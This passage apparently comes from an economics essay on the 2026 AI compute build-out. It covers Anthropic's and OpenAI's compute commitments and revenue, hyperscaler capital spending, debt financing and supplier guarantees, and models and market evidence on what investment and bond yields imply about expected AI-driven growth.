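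Anthropic was so short of compute that it tightened usage limits at peak hours and suffered repeated outages. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that Anthropic's service for developers was available 98.95% of the time, or about 92 hours of downtime a year. The industry standard of 99.99% allows less than one hour. Some business customers left for OpenAI, whose revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's failure to secure more compute was a "strategic misstep". But OpenAI was also short of compute and shut down its video app Sora to free some up.

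Users also complained that Claude had become worse at programming, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand and traced the problems with its programming tool, Claude Code, to three engineering mistakes. The best evidence is that Anthropic loosened its usage limits when it got more compute. In May, it rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with 220,000 Nvidia chips that belonged to Musk's companies. In the same announcement, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and ended the peak-hour reductions on some plans (The Pragmatic Engineer, *The Pulse*).

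Correcting the mistake seems to have been fairly cheap. An analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Colossus 1 deal might bring its owner $3 billion to $4 billion a year for 300 megawatts. That is $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, within the range Amodei had given for ordinary compute in February. But Anthropic was lucky that a rival had a whole data center to spare. Prices for AI chips had risen by 48%, according to The Decoder's article, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) quotes a cloud executive as saying that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026.

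Amodei had told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand, because paying customers then use compute that would have gone to research. Anthropic's second quarter fits this description. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and the company reported its first operating profit (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*).

Despite the compute shortage, Anthropic overtook OpenAI, which in March had reported revenue of $24 billion a year, though the two companies count revenue differently. This suggests that turning customers away cost Anthropic much less than would have justified ordering enough compute for the best case. Nobody knows how much faster Anthropic would have grown with enough compute.

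### Later orders

Anthropic then committed to buy much more compute. In November 2025, it had announced a plan to spend $50 billion on US data centers, compared with the $200 billion Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone (Ma, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, 2026). A year after that announcement, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, and annualized revenue of $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). 22V Research (2026) estimates that these deals would take the company from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade.

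Amodei had said he couldn't buy $1 trillion of compute a year. Anthropic's commitments total close to $1 trillion, but they run until 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, which is less than Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. Another $381 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. To keep earning two dollars per dollar of compute over that period, Anthropic would need revenue of about $235 billion a year, almost three times its annualized revenue in October 2026.

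Anthropic can also survive a larger mistake than before. It has $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two of its suppliers, Broadcom and Google, have also agreed to absorb some of the losses if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*.

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Sales rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and dissatisfaction with some of Anthropic's models, and expects growth to pick up again. Williams adds that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation. From May to October, annualized revenue grew at a pace of three- to fourfold a year. At that pace, annualized revenue would reach roughly $290 billion to $370 billion at the end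 of 2027.

Amodei's caution led Anthropic to order too little compute for early 2026, but it may well have been right for 2027. At the recent pace of revenue growth, a company that had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 would be heading for bankruptcy, even though Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026.

### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI has promised more relative to its sales. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune in December. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

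| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, autumn 2026 | $81 billion | about $50 billion |
| Signed compute contracts, November 2026 | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Contracts per dollar of annualized revenue | $8 | $15 |

*Contract values are from AIStockWire, which counts some contracts at their maximum value and leaves out some of the leases in Anthropic's $900.9 billion.*

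OpenAI's planned compute spending rose between February and July. In February, the company told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, which observers saw as a retreat from earlier plans. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July company presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Part of the increase may come from a broader definition. The July plan averages $171 billion a year, more than three times annualized revenue in November. Under the plan, revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. That growth of about 77% a year is far slower than either company has recently achieved, but it is incompatible with a long stall.

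Two months of flat revenue are too few to show that OpenAI ordered too much compute, and the July plan came before them. Its largest supplier, Oracle, has shown no sign yet of pulling back. In late November, Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract, worth about $300 billion, and that its next gigawatt-scale campus had all its permits. It is unclear how much of its orders OpenAI could cancel, because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for a year or more, those terms would largely determine whether it or its suppliers bore the loss.

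## Have lenders and shareholders held back the build-out?

Lenders and shareholders have made AI investment more expensive for some companies, but they had not slowed it much by late 2026. The four biggest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, had combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) of more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January, the four expected to spend about $640 billion over the year, and by the end of October they expected $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft made the only cut to planned spending in October, of $5 billion, and blamed other companies for delivering capacity late.

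### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasts of spending in 2027 range from $870 billion to more than $1.5 trillion, largely because analysts count different companies. The lowest is from the investment bank Jefferies, reported in ANI's *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026), and the highest is from the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The forecasts of two rating agencies fall in between. Song (2026) reports one in *Moody's Warns: Six Big US AI Companies to Spend Over $1 Trillion in 2027*, and S&P Global Ratings published the other in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026).

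| Forecaster (2026) | Companies counted | Spending in 2026 | Spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, July | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $695 billion | $870 billion |
| Moody's, December | Those four, Oracle and CoreWeave | $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| S&P, August | Those four, Oracle and SpaceX | – | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, October | Those four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

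The choice of companies explains only part of the gap. Jefferies made its forecast in July, and the four companies' own plans for 2026 have since passed it. Moody's and S&P count five of the same companies and differ only on the sixth. None of these totals is purely AI spending. Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026, for example, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

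Analysts expect the surge in capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027. It then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

Constant spending would still add to the capital stock, but more slowly each year. If a fifth of this capital wore out annually, the stock built up since 2020 would grow by about 70% in 2026, 55% in 2027 and 14% in 2030. Even the 2030 rate would be several times that of ordinary capital. But forecasters often just assume that a boom will calm down in distant years, and analysts have been raising their forecasts for nearer ones. TrendForce now expects spending to grow 60% in 2027, up from an earlier forecast of 50%.

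### Where the money comes from

Companies have paid for most of the build-out from their own earnings. According to Song, Moody's six companies had $644 billion of cash flow left after dividends in the year to June 2026, enough to cover about four-fifths of their planned spending for 2026. Using earnings this way is an investment by shareholders, who could have demanded the money as dividends or share buybacks instead.

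Lenders and buyers of new shares supply the rest, and their part is growing. *When Tech Giants Become "Shadow Banks"* (Ji, 2026) reports that S&P's six companies had raised more than $400 billion in debt and equity by the end of August, nearly all of it for AI infrastructure. S&P Global Ratings expects all six to spend more than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery before 2029. In its models, it generally assumes that AI revenue will grow faster in 2028 while spending grows more slowly.

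The world has enough savings to fund the build-out. By Epoch AI's figures, it saves roughly $28 trillion a year, and $800 billion is about 3% of that. Whether the build-out can continue depends on how many savers will accept the risk of lending to AI companies, and at what interest rate.

### How lenders financed Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that lenders had provided nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's US data centers, even though the company had no long record of steady profits when it announced the $50 billion plan in November 2025. Its annualized revenue was then below $9 billion, and lenders provided much of the debt before that revenue jumped in spring 2026.

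Funds run by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, are lending about $34.5 billion to pay for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. The borrower is a company set up for this one purchase, not Anthropic itself. The company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so there are always chips to seize if Anthropic stops paying.

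The lenders fall into three groups:

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | First | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale raises too little to repay the A lenders, Broadcom makes up the difference, up to a reported $29 billion.

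The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, who are protected both by Broadcom's guarantee and by being repaid before the B lenders get anything. Because the difference reflects both protections, Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth to investors. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it owed the full $34.5 billion. If the racks sold for $31 billion, the A lenders would recover everything without Broadcom's help, and the B lenders would lose more than three-quarters of their money. Broadcom would have to pay only if the racks sold for less than the $30 billion owed to the A lenders. If they sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the A lenders $10 billion.

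On $24 billion of debt, 2.75 points comes to $660 million a year. This probably understates how much the guarantee helped Anthropic, because it compares interest rates on debt that investors bought. A few specialized funds were willing to lend $4.5 billion without a guarantee at 8.5%. Raising $34.5 billion on the same terms would have been much harder, and might have been impossible at any reasonable rate.

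### The data centers

Anthropic also needed buildings for the chips. Project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A company called Fluidstack will rent the data centers and lease the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Lenders provided $3.2 billion at 7.75% for one site, Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Google's support starts only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to finish the buildings. Epoch AI suggests that the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support help explain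 the high rate.

The chips and buildings for a gigawatt of compute together need roughly $45 billion of debt, so each extra percentage point of interest adds about $450 million a year at first. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Even a five-point rise would increase that cost by only about a fifth, which Anthropic could afford while it earned two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. Higher interest rates alone are unlikely to stop a successful AI company, but lenders could stop it by refusing to lend.

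### Can one borrower settle the question?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. It adds that AI companies should be able to finance much larger projects if their revenue and the market keep growing.

Anthropic is a good test in one respect, because lenders committed much of the money before they knew how fast its revenue would rise. But only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion, about 9%, came without support from Google or Broadcom. The case mainly shows that lenders will finance an AI company when a large, profitable supplier shares the risk, and it is much weaker evidence about companies without such a supplier.

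It is also unclear how many more guarantees the suppliers can give. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would take about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $580 billion, minus whatever its customers had already repaid. Lenders would probably not trust one company to guarantee that much, so later deals would need more guarantors, or customers with repayment records good enough to borrow without one. Epoch AI expects the first deals to help create those records, which is plausible if the customers keep paying.

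A study of a successful deal also can't show how many other borrowers lenders turned away. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and relies heavily on debt, has had a much harder time borrowing. Its high-yield bonds yielded 15%, according to an earlier headline listed in EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). Many projects that would be profitable for Anthropic or Google are unprofitable at that rate.

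Epoch AI's conclusion therefore seems right for the largest AI companies in 2026 and probably 2027, but finance may already limit smaller companies.

### Signs of strain in late 2026

Amazon's third-quarter results show both the strain and how little it has changed so far. In the year to September, Amazon (2026) took in $168.3 billion from its operations and spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, fell from a surplus of $14.8 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $42.4 billion, which it could have avoided by investing a fifth less. The underlying business was strong, with cloud sales up 39% and the highest operating margin in the company's history.

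Amazon chose to borrow instead. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, partly because of the deficit and partly because of a weak holiday sales forecast, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, kept the $220 billion plan. According to Ji, Amazon then announced a loan facility of up to $80 billion, secured on the hardware it buys, and investors expect it to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Shareholders who dislike the spending can sell, but a lower share price does little to stop a company that can pay for most of its investment from earnings and borrow the rest.

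S&P has been more worried about Meta. On October 30, it changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, which means a downgrade is possible within two years. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) gives the agency's reasons. S&P expects Meta's capital expenditure to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, and thinks Meta has fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI. It forecasts that Meta's debt will rise from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times in 2027.

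That is a tenfold increase, but from almost nothing. Meta kept its AA- rating, the fourth-highest grade, and would still be among the safer borrowers after a one-step downgrade. EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta's AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow in the third quarter was a deficit of only $2.1 billion. About two days earlier, Meta had raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion.

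Bond investors have also started to charge the largest cloud companies more. A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a government bond of the same length. Li Chang, an analyst at S&P, told Ji that their spreads widened between September 2025 and July 2026 as they borrowed more. But spreads for the technology industry as a whole, and for companies in general, stayed low. AI borrowing doesn't seem to have crowded other companies out of the bond market either. S&P expects bond issuance by non-financial companies worldwide to grow 14% in 2026, or about 7% excluding the technology industry.

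The rise in government bond yields matters more for the total cost of borrowing. By November, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds was at its highest since 2007. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, warned that AI might be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed that high for more than a quarter or two. Riskier AI borrowers would be the most exposed, and AI infrastructure's share of new high-yield debt rose from 5% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026.

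Moody's expects higher financing costs to slow spending eventually if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, especially at companies with less financial flexibility. For 2027, however, it expects shortages of chips and electricity to slow US data center construction while demand for compute stays strong. That fits Microsoft's explanation for its October cut and suggests that, for now, these shortages limit the build-out more than financing does.

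### Guarantees keep the risk with a few companies

Debt figures include only part of what the big companies have promised to pay. In mid-2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure. They had also made $2.8 trillion of other commitments, most of which Moody's doesn't count as debt, including $1 trillion of data center leases that had not yet begun. *AI Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, also finds that these commitments go well beyond current spending and borrowing.

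Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said in October that large cloud companies sometimes effectively guarantee a data center project or support a smaller AI company without disclosing it. S&P had no estimate of how much debt this might add. Habib saw no need to change any ratings at that point and thought the main risk to them was profits falling short of expectations.

Guarantees make lending safer only if the guarantor can pay when the borrower can't. Google's position with Anthropic shows why this is uncertain. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, sells it computing power and guarantees rent for its data centers. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a customer and much of its investment, and would have to start paying the rent. Nvidia is in a similar position. It has promised lenders at several data centers to cover the shortfall if the assets lose too much value,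 which is most likely to happen when demand for its chips is falling.

A pension fund that lends to ten data centers is less diversified than it seems if most of them depend on Google, Broadcom or Nvidia. Tobias Adrian, a special adviser at the International Monetary Fund, warned that such connections could quickly spread one company's losses to the rest of the industry.

The guarantors are financially much stronger, however, than many companies in earlier booms. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that investment relative to depreciation has passed its dot-com peak, but the financing isn't yet as fragile as it was then. Google could also use the data centers itself if Anthropic alone got into trouble. Its guarantees would be most expensive if customers everywhere wanted less compute, because it would have to pay rent on buildings that nobody needed.

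### Caballero's model of a boom that pays for itself

So far, finance has depended on how much risk lenders will take. AI could also change how much people save. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) describes how a boom based on excessive optimism could make an economy permanently richer or collapse without lasting gains.

In the model, investment depends on q, the market price of existing capital divided by the cost of building it. The higher q is, the more it pays to build:

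growth rate of capital = ψ × ln(q) − depreciation rate

Here ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices and is unrelated to the ψ in Obstfeld's model. With Caballero's illustrative values (ψ of 0.4 and 5% depreciation), capital stays constant when q is 1.13, and grows by 11% a year when q is 1.5 and 23% a year when q is 2.

As companies install more AI, it takes over tasks from workers, and a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Owners save, and they value wealth for its own sake, so they accept a lower return as they get richer. Once the economy has settled, the required return is

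R = ρ / (1 + κW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth, and κ is how much they value wealth itself. Caballero sets ρ at 7% and κ at 1. Wealth of 1.3 then gives a required return of 3.0%, and wealth of 1.7 gives 2.6%. Cheaper finance makes it worthwhile to keep more capital, which makes the owners richer and finance cheaper still.

This loop can give the economy two stable states, one with little AI and one with a lot. With Caballero's values, the second has 31% more capital than the first and produces about 10% more. He chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates. The gain is a one-time rise in output, because the model limits how much work AI can do and has no lasting growth.

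Investors with accurate beliefs would never take the economy from the first point to the second, because the first steps don't pay enough and finance becomes cheap only after someone has installed the capital. The economy can get there if investors overestimate returns for a while. They bid up q, companies build faster, and the required return falls later. During the boom, interest rates rise because companies want so much money for investment. The high bond yields of 2026 are consistent with this, though inflation and government borrowing affect them too.

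The loop breaks if investors lose confidence too soon. In the model, they gradually notice that the extra returns aren't arriving, and their optimism fades according to

x(t) = x(0) / (1 + ht)

where x is the extra return they expect and h is how fast they learn. If they start out expecting four extra percentage points and h is 0.2 a year, they still expect two points after five years. If h is 1, they expect only two points after a single year. Meanwhile, the optimism needed to keep the boom going shrinks as capital accumulates. If enough capital is in place before confidence runs out, prices decline gently and the economy stays at the higher level. If not, prices drop suddenly, companies stop replacing worn-out capital, and the economy returns to where it started. A small but stubborn overestimate can therefore do more than a large one that investors soon correct.

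Prices fall in both cases, so a crash in AI shares wouldn't prove that the technology had failed. Wages never fall below their starting level in the model, and the investors who paid too much take the losses.

The real build-out is more fragile than the boom in Caballero's model. Many AI companies have lenders who could force them into bankruptcy, while Caballero's investors, like GATE's planner, have none. AI chips also lose value much faster than the capital in his model. At GATE's 30% annual depreciation, a stock of chips loses half its value in about two years, compared with about 14 years at Caballero's 5%. A boom in chips therefore has less time to become self-sustaining.

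However, the trap exists in his example only because AI capital returns about 2.9% after depreciation, slightly less than the roughly 3.0% that owners initially require. The model is therefore most relevant to the years before AI can do most work, when returns are uncertain and modest. If automated capital returned 50%, as in the earlier examples, investors would have good reason to build it even without excess optimism.

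## What do investment and asset prices reveal about expected growth and risk?

GATE calculates how much the world should invest given what AI might do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) instead ask what companies must expect from AI to justify their spending on it. They assume that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle expect their AI investments to at least break even after paying investors the required return.

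### From spending to productivity

The five companies spent about $150 billion a year on long-lived assets in 2022 and 2023, $226 billion in 2024, and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter use forecasts of $755 billion for 2026, which the companies' later plans exceed, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Spending from 2024 through 2027 would total $2,452 billion.

The estimate of how much AI capital existed before the boom assumes that the companies' 2022 spending of $155 billion only replaced worn-out capital. At 25% annual depreciation, that implies a stock of $620 billion.

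A company in the model keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the required return. If AI becomes m times as productive, the company should therefore hold m times as much capital. Reaching that level in one year, and then replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three, costs (in billions of dollars)

620 × (m − 1 + 0.25) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

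Setting this equal to 2,452 gives m = 2.69. The stock rises to about $1.67 trillion, which takes $1.2 trillion in the first year, and replacements cost another $1.25 trillion. If productivity rose by less than this, some of the spending would lose money. The required return doesn't affect the answer as long as it stays constant.

The companies are actually doing most of their building late in the period. With the yearly figures above, the stock would reach about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times its original size. So 2.7 is probably too low an estimate of what the companies expect, and Wachter and Wachter note that later spending implies a larger gain.

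### How much more output?

Output in the AI sector depends on productivity z and capital K:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

When z rises 2.69-fold, capital stays the same at first, so output rises only 2.69^(2/3) = 1.93-fold. Output rises another 39% once companies have expanded their capital to match, which brings the total increase to 2.69-fold.

The AI sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom, so this adds about 5% to GDP. A more direct calculation gives the same figure. With a required return of 15% and 25% depreciation, each dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year. Owners of capital receive a third of output in the model, so each dollar of capital must produce $1.20 of output a year. The extra $1.05 trillion of capital then produces about $1.26 trillion a year.

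The one-third share is a standard value for the whole economy, but data centers employ few people, so capital may well receive more than a third of what the AI sector produces. If capital received two-thirds, the same spending would imply half as much extra output.

Uncertainty about how much of the $155 billion spent in 2022 was for AI matters less. Some of the money went to warehouses and offices. If only half was for AI, and the other spending stayed constant, productivity would have to rise 4.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. But the AI sector would also have started half as large, so GDP would still rise by about 5%.

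### Why is investment speeding up?

In standard models of adjustment costs, companies respond to a one-time gain in productivity with a burst of investment that then slows as the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want shrinks. AI spending growth has instead accelerated, from 51% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and the forecasts imply 98% growth in 2026.

Wachter and Wachter leave this puzzle for later research, which they think should account for manufacturing lead times and power supply. From 2029, they assume that companies close a third of the remaining gap each year. A $900 billion gap would shrink by $300 billion in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $133 billion in the third. This assumption also makes investment slow down after each gain, so it doesn't explain the acceleration. The assumption affects how soon output rises, but not how much it rises.

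Companies may also have become more optimistic as models improved and sales grew. If so, their spending in 2026 and 2027 reflects their current expectations better than the four-year total does.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Only the first 2.7-fold gain comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another gain of the same size in 2029 and a 50% chance of one in 2030.

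| Scenario | Chance | Further gains | Output added by 2030 | Added growth per year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% | None | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Transformative | 50% | One | 20% | 2.6% | 19% |
| Singularity | 25% | Two | 58% | 6.8% | 39% |

*Added growth is the compound rate over the seven years 2024 to 2030 and comes on top of ordinary growth.*

They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a gain will happen, so the last two rows are illustrations rather than estimates. The spending itself supports only the moderate scenario, in which growth rises from about 2.5% a year to a little over 3%. That would be a large effect for one technology, but growth would still be close to its historical rate. Even in the singularity scenario, growth reaches only about 9% a year, which is far from explosive.

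AI company leaders expect more than this. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion a year together. That is about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first gain. Reaching it would take three more gains instead of two.

Share prices provide an estimate of expected growth after 2030. In May 2026, yearly dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of the share price. If investors require a return of about 8%, from a 2.7% real interest rate plus a 5% equity premium, they must expect dividends to grow by roughly 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of a 2.7-fold gain would produce about that much expected growth.

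The 7% depends heavily on the assumed premium. If investors accepted a premium of 2%, the same prices would imply dividend growth of less than 4%. High share prices alone therefore can't show whether investors expect fast growth or accept low returns.

### Can we trust what companies believe?

Even if the calculation is right, it measures what managers expect, and they could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. Applying the same method to that boom would have suggested a large productivity gain that never came. If AI companies are making a similar mistake, some of their investments will lose money and they will later invest less, which would reduce the projected gain in GDP.

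A race between companies could also inflate spending. Wachter and Wachter test this by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain is still large for every company, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

This test doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that expects to win its rivals' customers has a reason to expand even if productivity stays the same. Suppose five equal companies each expect to end up with 40% of the market. Together, they would build twice as much as the market needs. Their capital would rise 2.69-fold even if productivity rose only 1.35-fold, and GDP would gain about 1% instead of 5%.

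Spending may also understate the true gain. Managers who dislike risk or change may invest less than their forecasts justify, as Anthropic did when it ordered too little compute for early 2026. Companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. Windfall Trust considers spending a good measure of what AI companies believe, but notes that the results depend on assumptions about market power and the odds of further gains.

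Still, the spending is hard to reconcile with very low estimates of AI's effect. Wachter and Wachter compare their results with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. In their moderate scenario, GDP rises by about 3% before companies add any capital, which is roughly four times Acemoglu's figure. Unless duplication accounts for most of the build-out, the companies must expect AI to have a considerably larger effect than Acemoglu estimated.

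### Why would booms raise the equity premium?

The prospect of sudden gains also changes the returns that investors require. The next table shows the effect when investors have a risk aversion of 3 and there is a 4% chance of a boom each year.

| Economy | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| AI produces 8% of output | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| AI produces 39% of output | 4.2% | 1.0% |
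| AI dominates the economy | 4.2% | 3.5% |

*From Wachter and Wachter. Rates are after inflation.*

Once AI dominates the economy, the safe interest rate is about half a percentage point higher than without AI, and the equity premium is about three percentage points higher. Both effects are much weaker while AI remains a small part of the economy.

A chance of good news makes shares riskier because shares then pay off most when people are already rich. In the last row, a boom immediately makes everyone's consumption 1.93 times as large. With a risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar is then worth only 1/1.93³, or about 14%, of what it was worth before. A 4% chance of a 93% gain adds 3.7 points to the expected return on shares, but investors value it at only about half a point. They require the other three points or so as extra return for holding an asset that pays off when they need the money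 least.

The Ramsey rule helps explain the total rise in expected returns. Wachter and Wachter set the willingness to shift consumption over time at 1, so the expected return on all wealth rises one for one with expected growth. Risk aversion determines how that rise is split between the safe rate and the premium on shares. The safe rate rises by about two percentage points if risk aversion is 1, but by less than a tenth of a point if it is 6, with almost all of the increase going into the premium.

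All this assumes that everyone gains from a boom. If many people lost their jobs to AI, AI shares would pay off just when they needed money, and they might accept a lower return in exchange for that protection. The economist Andrew Chen, whose work Wachter and Wachter contrast with their own, studies the case in which a singularity is bad for investors, which could lower the premium.

A three-percentage-point rise in the required return would slow the build-out only modestly. It would raise the yearly cost of AI capital from 40% to 43% of the investment, and the model's formula implies that companies would want about 10% less of it. The effect would be larger for longer-lived assets. With the model's values for the rest of the economy, a 5% required return and 7% depreciation, the same rise would reduce the desired stock by about 28%. So a higher equity premium might hold back power plants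 and buildings more than chips.

### What should interest rates show?

Interest rates can be used to test whether investors expect transformative AI, without relying on what AI companies believe. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. Under the Ramsey rule, people require a higher return to save if they expect to be much richer later or expect AI to kill everyone. But real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

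Suppose everyone is certain that consumption will grow by 2% a year for ten years and then by 30% a year for twenty. With θ at 1 and impatience at 2%, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be about 23%. If everyone expected 2% growth throughout, the rate would be 4%.

A modest chance of explosive growth would raise the 30-year rate only slightly, however. If investors saw a 20% chance of the fast path and an 80% chance of steady 2% growth, the rate would be about 4.7%. In the fast future, people would be so rich that the bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them, so the bond would lose about a fifth of its value today. Spread over 30 years, that loss adds 0.7 percentage points to the annual rate. A 20% chance of extinction within that time would have the same effect. The possibility of fast growth wouldn't affect a ten-year bond, which pays out before that growth begins.

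Low long-term interest rates are strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth the most likely outcome, but much weaker evidence that they rule it out.

Economists also disagree about whether faster growth always raises interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new products rather than more of the existing ones, an extra dollar might remain valuable to people who are much richer, because it could buy things that don't exist today. Chow and his coauthors find that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates, although several earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship. None of this evidence comes from economies growing at close to 30% a year.

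### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields change when AI companies release new models. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at the current price and holds it to maturity. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, both before and after adjusting for inflation, and were still lower six weeks later.

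To check whether this could be luck, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Using the 15 trading days on either side of each release, they estimate about a 4% probability that changes this large would occur by chance. With 30 trading days on either side, the probability rises to 13%, so the evidence for all releases together is fairly weak.

The result becomes stronger when good news is separated from bad. After 17 of the releases, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that general AI would arrive sooner than they had before. Yields fell clearly around these releases, but not around the 13 after which users predicted a later date. The result doesn't depend on any single release, though it can lose statistical significance when certain groups of two or three releases are excluded.

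Investors seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and his coauthors would predict. In a simple model, the results imply that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points across all 30 releases. That would wipe out most of a rich country's normal growth, which is hard to believe. The results could also mean that investors now see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely, but the required change is similarly large.

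Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations:

- AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose income.
- Shareholders may save more as they get richer and put some of the money into bonds, as in Caballero's model.
- Faster growth may make US government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose.

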